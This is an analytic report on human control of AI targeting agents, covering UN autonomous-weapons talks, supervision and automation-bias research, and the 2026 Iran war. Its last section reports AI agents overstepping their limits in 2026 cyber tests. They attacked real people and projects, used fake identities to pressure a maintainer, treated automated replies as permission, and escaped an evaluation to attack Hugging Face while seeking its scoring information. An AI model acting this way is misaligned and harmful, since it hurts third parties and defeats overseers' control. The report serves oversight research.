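In *Agenda item 5(b)*, a 2020 statement to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US delegation explained the American position by arguing that machines are not "intervening moral agents," so people remain responsible for what they do with a weapon, however autonomous it is. In a companion statement, *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), the delegation asked when the law of war allows a decision-maker to rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective. The question applies equally to an agent that only gives advice.

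Diplomats at the talks have since combined the two vocabularies. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control," without the word "meaningful." Some critics noticed the omission, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a September 2026 side event whose title includes "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'."

### The UN talks

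The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. A group of governmental experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on elements for a possible agreement, and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

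The December 2025 draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects commanders can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. For other autonomous weapons, states should keep a responsible chain of command, make timely deactivation possible, and limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. The weapon must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. Most of these limits could be copied into the authorization record for the brigade's agent in the valley.

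The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported a later draft as a basis for negotiation but wanted two additions. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine such weapons being used in a realistic battle without risking unlawful attacks, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers.

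It would also restrict the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature," such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank is always a military object, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry civilians by the afternoon. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, according to the ICRC, but the July 2026 draft did not. Human Rights Watch (2026) also wanted a ban on targeting people, but was willing to leave it for later negotiations to keep what the draft already offered.

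The consensus that followed was weaker than it looked. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting. Another United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that its references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard. So the phrase Davidovic relies on has consensus partly because at least one government thinks it adds nothing to existing law.

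### What the November 2026 review conference decided

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 and did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the instrument could still be a binding protocol.

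Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Around 100 countries favored binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The United States had suggested non-binding guidelines that would take five years to draft, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

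Reports conflict on whether two American allies, France and Germany, wanted binding rules. IBTimes UK, citing NPR, lists them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for such rules. The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*, citing The Guardian, says they wanted only a political commitment, as did Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye.

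The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement." Campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate," according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The ICRC regretted the lack of a negotiating mandate and noted that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier. Those states could take the subject to another forum, as Human Rights Watch recommended in 2021 in case the convention's members failed to act. Russia and the United States couldn't veto a treaty negotiated there, but it wouldn't bind them unless they joined.

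### Whether these texts reach agents that only advise

The December 2025 draft defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator." An agent that shows an officer three targets and waits doesn't engage anything, so it appears to fall outside this definition. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that a person can make all the decisions on targeting and force when a drone is remotely operated. Such a drone would presumably remain outside the definition even if its operator got the target from an agent.

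Before the group adopted its report in September, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that whether a system meets the definition depends on what it "is capable of" doing, whatever its designers intended, according to the United Nations transcript. If a headquarters connects an agent to a missile launcher and adds an approval step that an administrator can switch off, the system could arguably engage targets without human intervention. It could therefore fall within the definition even when officers approve every shot. The Pentagon's definitions depend partly on intended use, so the same system could fall into a different category under them.

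The chair also said that a "specific group of targets" means one that military personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. That exception doesn't apply if the system chooses which objects to attack within a broad class. The Pentagon makes nearly the same distinction, but neither accounts for cases where an agent picks out the formation and an officer merely accepts it.

The UN text probably covers some agents connected to weapons but not most of those that advise. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that states may be missing a chance to align the weapons talks with broader discussions of military AI. One of those discussions, the Responsible AI in the Military Domain process, considers the whole life cycle of a system. Its expert commission made human moral agency central to its non-binding guidance.

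Davidovic relies on both processes. But the UN requirement of human judgment applies to autonomous weapons, and many of the agents she criticizes wouldn't count as such. They conflict with the reasons behind the requirement more than with its wording. For example, when an officer approves one of three candidates that an agent has chosen from 300, a human makes the final choice, but only after the agent has ruled out the other 297.

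| Standard | Whether the officer's approval meets it |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09's "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Probably, if the directive applies, since it sets no threshold |
| Meaningful human control | Only if she has the time and information to make a real choice |
| The December 2025 UN draft | The requirement probably doesn't apply, because the system waits for her |
| Davidovic's minimum | No, if the agent's sifting is the main explanation of the strike |

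### Rivals, human error and AI supervisors

An army that keeps language models out of targeting may lose to one that doesn't. Davidovic agrees that speed is a main driver of success in battle and that these agents are probably the best tool for the job. A mutual ban would also be hard to verify, since inspectors can count launchers but can't tell from the site of a strike whether a language model sorted the intelligence. Project Ploughshares notes that the United States and China have little trust in each other and no binding agreement on military AI.

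This is a strong case against abstaining alone, but it has no bearing on whether the officer's judgment has become nominal. A government that considers the agents necessary could say so and defend them on their results, without claiming that a human makes the decision. It could also abstain from only some uses, for example by letting agents search for evidence but never discard any that suggests civilians are present. That would reduce speed somewhat, though probably much less than a ban would.

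People also make terrible targeting mistakes, so keeping them in charge isn't automatically safer. At the preparatory meeting, Russia argued that autonomous weapons offer big advantages in reducing harm. It gave no figures, but the idea isn't absurd, since an agent can read every patrol report when an analyst would be too tired to. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that such systems don't understand context as people do and that the risk of misidentifying a target is "incredibly high." Neither claim appears to have been tested in a public study comparing the errors of targeting agents with those of human staffs.

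Even a good study would settle only part of the dispute. Davidovic lists four reasons for wanting human judgment: safety, the ability to assign responsibility, human dignity and institutional stability. A finding that agents make fewer errors would address the concern about safety. Someone who cares mainly about dignity could still object, but would have to accept that more civilians might die as a result.

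A second AI agent could check the first. In the warehouse case, an agent assigned only to find evidence against each strike might have recovered the patrol's report. Davidovic doubts that these agents could be supervised without AI, and she leaves open whether supervision by AI would be good enough. The supervising agent also has to interpret evidence, and if both agents run on the same model, they may overlook the same things. The people above them would be judging whether the agents work properly, which takes different training from judging whether to bomb a warehouse. Such a check could well save lives, but it wouldn't make the strike any more the officer's own decision.

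The hardest part of turning Davidovic's view into a rule is drawing the line between support and decision. Every map and intelligence summary leaves something out, and if leaving things out counts as deciding, commanders have never made their own decisions. Davidovic says one of the most important questions in the debate is when human judgment is too far from the outcome. She suggests setting the limit according to why people wanted human judgment and how they ordinarily explain outcomes, but she doesn't propose a figure or a test.

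Her contrast with older software suggests one possible test, which is whether a person chose the filter. An officer who asks for every radar return in the valley since midnight will miss things, but she knows what she excluded. If she asks an agent to show her what matters, the agent works out the criteria as it goes, and she may never learn what they were. Many real requests will fall in between, such as an instruction to ignore reports more than 12 hours old and use discretion about the rest.

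## Whether a supervisor can stop a fast agent in time

Davidovic doubts that anyone can supervise an AI agent in real time, while the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine calls for people to monitor actions that AI starts. Part of this dispute is empirical, since engineers can time how long an agent takes to do something irreversible, and psychologists have spent decades studying how people notice that a machine has gone wrong.

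### Four conditions for supervision

Richard and colleagues draw on human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, to describe what a supervisor needs. She must understand the system accurately, including what it will probably do next and the limits of its abilities. She must also know enough about the situation to tell when something is wrong, and have the authority and time to step in before the damage is done.

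Suppose an agent assigns reconnaissance drones and sends one toward the border of a neutral country. The watch officer can stop the drone from crossing only if she knows that the agent might do this, sees that the drone's course is unusual, is allowed to cancel the order without asking anyone, and has time to cancel it before the drone reaches the border.

AI agents make the first two conditions harder to meet. An agent with persistent memory may behave differently from one week to the next, so a supervisor's understanding of it, accurate after training, can go out of date. Richard and colleagues report that displays that explain a system's behavior tend to help operators notice more. But some of these displays add to the operator's workload, and an explanation can make a wrong recommendation sound more plausible.

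A supervisor's authority also has to include a control that works. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), a campaigner's commentary, describes a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat. Even three minutes, which is a long time for software, does not help a supervisor whose commands have no effect.

### The intervention window

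The intervention window is the time between the first sign that an agent is going wrong and the moment its action can no longer be undone. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes eight tool calls of 1.5 seconds each, 12 seconds in all, and the last call sends an order that nobody can recall. Its supervisor needs 5 seconds to notice a problem, 10 to understand it and 5 to act, a total of 20 seconds. Even if the first sign appears as the run starts, the order goes out 8 seconds before she can use her authority to stop it.

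That calculation holds only if the first sign appears at the very start. If it appears when the fourth call finishes, she has 6 seconds. In this example, she has (8 − k) × 1.5 seconds, where k is the number of calls already finished when the sign appears. Training that cut her reaction time from 20 seconds to 15 would not let her stop the agent in time in either case. Similarly, Richard and colleagues report that in studies of remote supervision, the time available often predicted a successful takeover better than the operator's experience did.

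A mandatory hold before the eighth call, like the one Oktenli proposes, gives the supervisor more time to intervene. A supervisor who sees the problem at the fourth call needs a hold of at least 14 seconds. A 30-second hold would be enough even if the problem became visible only as the last call began, but the run would then take 42 seconds instead of 12. That delay could be fatal for a ship under missile attack, though it would hardly matter for a fuel delivery.

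No hold is long enough if the supervisor can't see any sign that something is wrong. In the warehouse example, the agent left out the report about the families, so everything on the officer's screen looked right. Another minute with the same screen would not have given her a reason to intervene.

### How many proposals one person can review

A hold gives a supervisor time to consider one action, but she may be watching several agents at once. Suppose six agents each make 20 proposals an hour, and each proposal takes 45 seconds to review. Reviewing one hour's 120 proposals would take her 90 minutes. In an hour, she could either review 80 of them fully and leave 40 unexamined, or spend 30 seconds on each of the 120 without a break.

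People can't work well at full capacity. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel each manage 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, redirecting them in flight. Performance and awareness fell significantly at 16. The results suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70 percent of the time. By that standard, the supervisor has 2,520 usable seconds an hour, enough for 56 proposals, which is slightly fewer than the number three agents produce.

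| Arrangement | Attention needed per hour | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Six agents, each proposal reviewed singly | 5,400 seconds (150 percent) | A third of the proposals get no review. |
| The same, with a 60-second hold on each proposal | 5,400 seconds (150 percent) | Each agent may spend 20 minutes of every hour waiting, and 40 proposals an hour still get no review. |
| Three agents | 2,700 seconds (75 percent) | The agents produce half as much. |
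| Six agents, with similar proposals in batches of five and 90 seconds per batch | 2,160 seconds (60 percent) | Each proposal gets 18 seconds, and the first in a batch waits two minutes for the fifth. |

A hold therefore determines what happens to the 40 proposals that nobody reads, but it does not help supervisors read more of them. Aborting those proposals discards a third of the agents' work, while letting them through leaves a third of the agents' actions unsupervised.

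Batching makes sense when the proposals are alike, such as sending five trucks to the same depot, but it is dangerous when four proposals concern rocket launchers and the fifth concerns a fuel tanker that looks like one. A headquarters could also assign three supervisors, which would bring each down to 50 percent, but commanders adopt agents partly so that they need fewer people.

Averages also understate the problem. Three agents keep one supervisor 75 percent busy on an ordinary day, but if an attack doubles their output, the demand returns to 150 percent. Richard and colleagues make a similar point with a hypothetical system that reassigns tasks whenever a unit's status changes. The number of items each officer has to monitor depends on how much the system produces, regardless of staff size, so officers have the least time to intervene when the fighting is heaviest.

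### Experiments on monitoring and automation

It is optimistic to assume that the 20-second supervisor was alert when the trouble started. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with varying amounts of help from an expert system, then made the system fail. Poor awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought passivity was the most likely cause, since people who only watch take in less than people who have to choose.

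Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 such experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved routine performance and tended to lighten the workload, but it also reduced people's awareness and made them perform worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when automation went beyond analyzing information to selecting actions. They are therefore more likely with an agent that recommends which vehicle to strike than with a program that puts a yellow box around a vehicle.

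People also tend to follow a machine's advice, or to relax when it gives no warning, even when better evidence is in front of them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students do a simulated flight task, some with the help of a computer that pointed out events reliably but not perfectly. When the computer missed an event, the students using it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had to watch the gauges themselves. Some of the students using the computer also followed its wrong recommendations even though accurate gauges contradicted them.

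Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that experts show automation bias too, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. The finding about experts matters because students with little at stake may be poor stand-ins for targeting officers. The finding about training is a problem for the Pentagon, which relies on training as one of its main ways to ensure that humans exercise real judgment. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, expect generative models to make automation bias worse because they write articulate recommendations with precise coordinates.

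### People overseeing software agents

Programmers are the first large group to supervise AI agents daily, so researchers have begun to study them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes introduced a defect that passed the automatic checks, and sometimes introduced a defect that made them fail. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and how their pulse changed.

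Participants readily found defects that made the checks fail, but they often missed defects that didn't, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some saw the evidence but misread it. Clicks and eye movements alone are therefore not enough to establish that a person is supervising.

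Several of the 12 regular AI users interviewed before the experiment described how their checking lapsed. One examined the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. This is reasonable when a tool is usually right, but it makes rare errors easier to miss. Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it."

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers work. The developers supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although code with silent defects also passes. More encouragingly,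 much of their supervision took place before the agent acted, when they did not have to keep up with it.

Watching an agent's reasoning as it works is less promising. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another interview study, several software practitioners said they skip the reasoning an agent displays because reading it takes too much time or attention. One said that following it closely would turn the user into "more of a maintainer of AI."

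An officer cannot undo a strike the way a programmer can rerun code or restore yesterday's version. But officers also have formal procedures, colleagues who check their work and a stronger reason to be careful. No public study has tested serving officers with a targeting agent in a similar experiment, so nobody outside the armed forces can say which difference matters more.

### The Patriot shootdowns and USS Vincennes

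Armed forces have supervised fast automated weapons for decades, and two of their worst mistakes are well documented. Neither weapon was an AI agent.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aviators. One was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The battery's software classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery received no identification signal from it. Britain's defense ministry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The crew had trained to recognize generic threats and had little practice spotting false alarms, and the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given them a wider view of the airspace.

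On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recounts that the software reported an incoming ballistic missile and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The officer had the authority to stop the launch but didn't know that giving the order removed the last chance to do so.

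In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot missile defense system operated largely automatically and that the Army had taught crews to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in the 2003 Iraq war the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force recommended more operator involvement.

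The other case is harder to blame on a machine. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending toward them. The Navy's investigation found that the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. It suggested that stress and expecting an attack had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data.

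The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado deferred to its software's wrong classification, while the crew of the Vincennes misread correct information from its software. A rule to trust the software less would have helped in the first case and done harm in the second. Both crews had far longer than 20 seconds, but neither realized in time that it had misidentified the approaching aircraft.

### The pace of targeting in the Iran war

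Most of the public figures on AI-assisted targeting come from the 2026 war with Iran. In May, Cameron Stanley told a conference that US forces had struck 13,000 targets in 38 days with the help of Maven Smart System, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. These included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defense targets, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. CSIS reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

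Officials have also said that targeting is much faster now. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had helped "compress targeting timelines from days into seconds." The statement also credits AI with cutting the time to synchronize targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. The two figures can't describe the same process, and Stanley didn't define either one or say how long an officer spent on a target.

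The pace alone doesn't show whether people reviewed the targets carefully. The 38-day total averages about 14 targets an hour, and the first day's total averages one every 86 seconds. But many people worked at the same time, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. If one officer had spent 30 minutes on each of the first 1,000 targets, the work would have taken 500 hours, which 63 officers could do in an eight-hour shift. Stanley put the number of Maven users at more than 50,000 in May, fewer than CSIS had extrapolated but far more than this would require. Careful review was therefore possible at that pace, but whether it took place is unknown. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, calls the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear.

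It is also uncertain how much of the target selection the software did. Several unnamed sources told CNN that Anthropic's Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Kane and Chaudhry, citing The Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This is a stronger claim than CSIS's, because helping to strike a target could mean only matching it with an aircraft. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what its AI tools had produced in the war.

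Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot," in a statement quoted by CSET. Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions." Both statements could be true even if officers had only seconds for each approval, since neither describes how decisions are made. Stanley gave a more substantive account, acknowledging that machines and people both make mistakes but arguing that a team in which a person supplies context and legal judgment makes fewer.

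Critics draw conclusions that go beyond the published facts. Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that the speed and volume of the strikes "are, I think, AI-enabled," a plausible inference from the numbers. The Arms Control Association reports that others claim overreliance on AI caused targeting errors. That claim needs evidence about particular strikes, and in the best-known case, the Minab school, RUSI points to faulty historical data and human carelessness.

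### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, witnesses at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission is a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives that can't pass legislation. The five witnesses at the hearing, titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

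This warning about what could happen agrees with the laboratory research, but it wasn't a finding about how officers had worked in Iran. Nobody on the witness list spoke for the Pentagon, which has the records that could confirm or refute the warning.

The commission also entered into the record a 2024 +972 Magazine article about Lavender, an Israeli system that marked suspected militants in Gaza. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing. The Israeli military disputed the article and said its analysts examine targets independently. The 20-second figure, if accurate, is one of very few published figures for how long human review lasts in war, though it concerns another country's forces and a system that was not an agent.

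Two months before the hearing, three House members had introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons. The word "or" weakens this requirement, because an officer who merely watches might satisfy it. A stronger provision would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI, which would give an officer something to compare with the screen. If each check took five minutes, verifying 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours of work, a modest amount for a large headquarters.

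### Where on-the-loop supervision is defensible

Missile defense, where a crew has no time to approve each shot, is the strongest case for letting a machine act unless someone stops it. The human decision that matters most comes earlier, when an officer chooses whether to switch on the automatic mode. The officer may have hours to consider whether friendly aircraft are nearby and whether an attack is likely. The Patriot cases suggest that commanders should put much of their effort into this decision and into making sure crews know which mode the system is in.

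Supervision on the loop also works when the agent's actions are easy to reverse. If an agent sends a drone to the wrong valley and the staff can call it back at any time in the next ten minutes, a supervisor who needs 20 seconds to intervene has enough time. The speed of the tool calls no longer matters, because the supervisor can act until the effect becomes permanent. A reversible mistake can still do harm, since the right valley goes unwatched during a long flight to the wrong one.

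A headquarters with many agents might instead supervise by exception, with a person reviewing only the cases that a rule selects. If the rule sends 30 of the 120 hourly proposals to the supervisor, she needs 1,350 seconds, or 38 percent of the hour, to review them. This method fails when the rule misses a bad proposal. An agent that decides for itself when to consult her may not recognize its own mistake, and she won't be alerted to a defect that produces no warning. A fixed rule outside the model, such as referring every irreversible action, is easier to trust. She could also review a random tenth of the other 90 proposals, for a total of 1,755 seconds, or 49 percent of the hour. This would catch only some of the errors the rule missed, but it would let her estimate how many there were.

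In their 2025 paper for the Institute for National Strategic Studies, Annett and Giordano propose dividing the work by function, giving software more latitude to gather intelligence and classify sensor data but requiring immediate human approval to designate or engage a target. They accept that people will slow the system down because, in their view, only people can weigh whether the expected harm is proportionate. They also want every anomaly to produce a signal early enough "to enable response before consequence," which in effect requires an adequate intervention window. Davidovic would object that they give agents the most freedom at the stage where an agent can leave out a crucial report.

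### What armed forces could measure

Richard and colleagues exclude supervision from their assessment of test methods because evidence on it requires experiments with human operators, but they recommend recording how often operators reject a proposal and why. A low rejection rate is ambiguous by itself, because an officer who approves 98 percent of an agent's proposals may have an excellent agent or may have stopped reading the proposals.

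A headquarters could test whether its officers notice an agent's mistakes by planting known errors in proposals during exercises and counting how many they catch. Airport security services already test screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The headquarters would need to keep the planted proposals well away from live weapons. It would also have to plant different kinds of error, since an officer who spots every wrong coordinate may still miss a report that the agent has left out.

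Measuring how often officers miss errors takes many planted errors. If officers catch all of 30, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that it is below 1 percent, they would have to catch about 300 in a row. The errors should also be rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people in a simulated baggage search missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A test in which planted errors are common would therefore underestimate how often officers miss rare ones.

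The same exercises could record how long officers take from the first visible sign of a problem to a completed stop, at ordinary and wartime tempo. Testers could then compare the slowest tenth of these times with the intervention window for each kind of action. If 20 seconds is typical but one officer in ten needs 50 seconds, a 30-second hold is too short in at least a tenth of cases.

A staff without agents should face the same planted errors, because human analysts miss errors too. No armed force appears to have published such results for a targeting agent. If officers working with an agent caught as many errors as the staff without one, and stopped bad actions in time, Davidovic's objections about safety would be much weaker. If they approved nearly everything, including the planted errors, a signature on each strike would be weak evidence that anyone had checked it.

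## Whether agents stay within the limits they are given

A supervisor has less to catch if agents rarely exceed their limits. Most public evidence on how often they do comes from 2026, when several AI agents exceeded theirs during civilian tests and the testers published what happened.

An agent can exceed its authority in three ways. It can ignore a limit, as when a planning agent is told not to task another brigade's drones and tasks one anyway. It can misread a limit, as when an agent tries to stay out of "the northern sector" but uses last month's map, which shows the sector as smaller than it is now. It can also take a series of steps that are each permitted but together exceed its authority. For example, an agent allowed to move one air defense battery at a time might move three in turn and leave a bridge undefended.

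These failures need different remedies. An enforcement point outside the model can block the drone order. But it will let the agent into the northern sector if it relies on the same old map, and it will approve all three battery moves unless it tracks what still covers the bridge.

### The British test runs of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally produced one of the best-documented cases of agents exceeding their limits. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that testers ran 122 times with seven models in late July. Each agent had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a piece of data. The testers gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions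 against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who saw through the attempt and refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5, a restricted model from Anthropic, took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 percent), one of Sol's 35 (3 percent) and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. These percentages are rough because the runs were not independent. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left in public.

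It is unclear whether these agents disobeyed their instructions. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not cover use of the open internet. AISI had not been sure that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions about it. A captain ordered to take a hill is expected to know, without being told, that she may not rob the village below. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led agents to treat the task as impossible within bounds, though other agents went out of bounds with correct instructions.

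AISI later tested whether a plainer statement would have helped. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions and let it continue. They repeatedly edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. When they asked the model whether continuing would cause harm, it often answered that it would, and then continued. In its reasoning, the model also mistook real targets for simulated ones, but never the reverse. This is much stronger evidence that the model ignored a limit than the July runs provided.

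Anthropic ran its own replays, which Kumari (2026) describes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. From one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Because the replays start partway through a run known to have ended badly, they show how likely the attack was from that point, but not how often a fresh run would get that far. They also show that the choice of model makes a large difference even when the instructions and history are the same.

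### Authorized names, wrong targets

An agent that misreads a limit can appear to obey it. Irregular, a firm that tests models for OpenAI, told agents that they had no internet access and gave them a fictional target to attack. But the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and the fictional target had the same name as a real website. OpenAI reports that the model broke into the real website. Because the name was on the list of permitted targets, a program that checked targets by name would have allowed the attack.

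In the AISI runs, Mythos 5 similarly mistook two real software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in keywords and network records, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). Its earlier reasoning included a note that the website the developers used was probably real.

Such cases may be rare. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The company then scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is only partly reassuring, because the reviewer was a Claude model and could share the blind spots of the models it reviewed.

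Military target lists have the same weakness. Two warehouses may both be called Warehouse 12, or a building may have changed hands since someone added it to the list. RUSI points to faulty historical data in the Minab school strike. A check that compares a proposed target with a stored list would repeat any such error in the list.

### Two scope tests that disagree

In September 2026 AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, run entirely in simulation with the cyber filters off. AISI measured how often an agent completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 percent of runs for a pre-release version of Astra, 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. When AISI reworded the instructions to restrict the task explicitly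 to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An instruction to ask first is therefore a weak safeguard if the agent also interprets the answer. A headquarters could avoid the problem by having the enforcement point accept only a signed approval for the particular action, so that the agent's interpretation of an ambiguous message cannot release any action.

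OpenAI's test ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security vendor's commentary, quotes the company as saying that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for Astra. Both results could be accurate, since the tests may differ in how clearly they state the boundary, how hard the task is and how much an agent can gain by crossing it. A buyer who saw only one result would choose the wrong model for the conditions of the other test. Because each score describes how a model behaves in a particular test, an armed force would need to run its own test with the tools and orders it intends to use.

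AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation, which could bias the result either way. A model might attack more freely when its reasoning treats the victims as fictional, or hold back when it treats the exercise as a test of its behavior.

### The Hugging Face attack and a shelved release

In the largest incident, in July, agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed mainly to want information about how the evaluation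 scored them, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it had ended.

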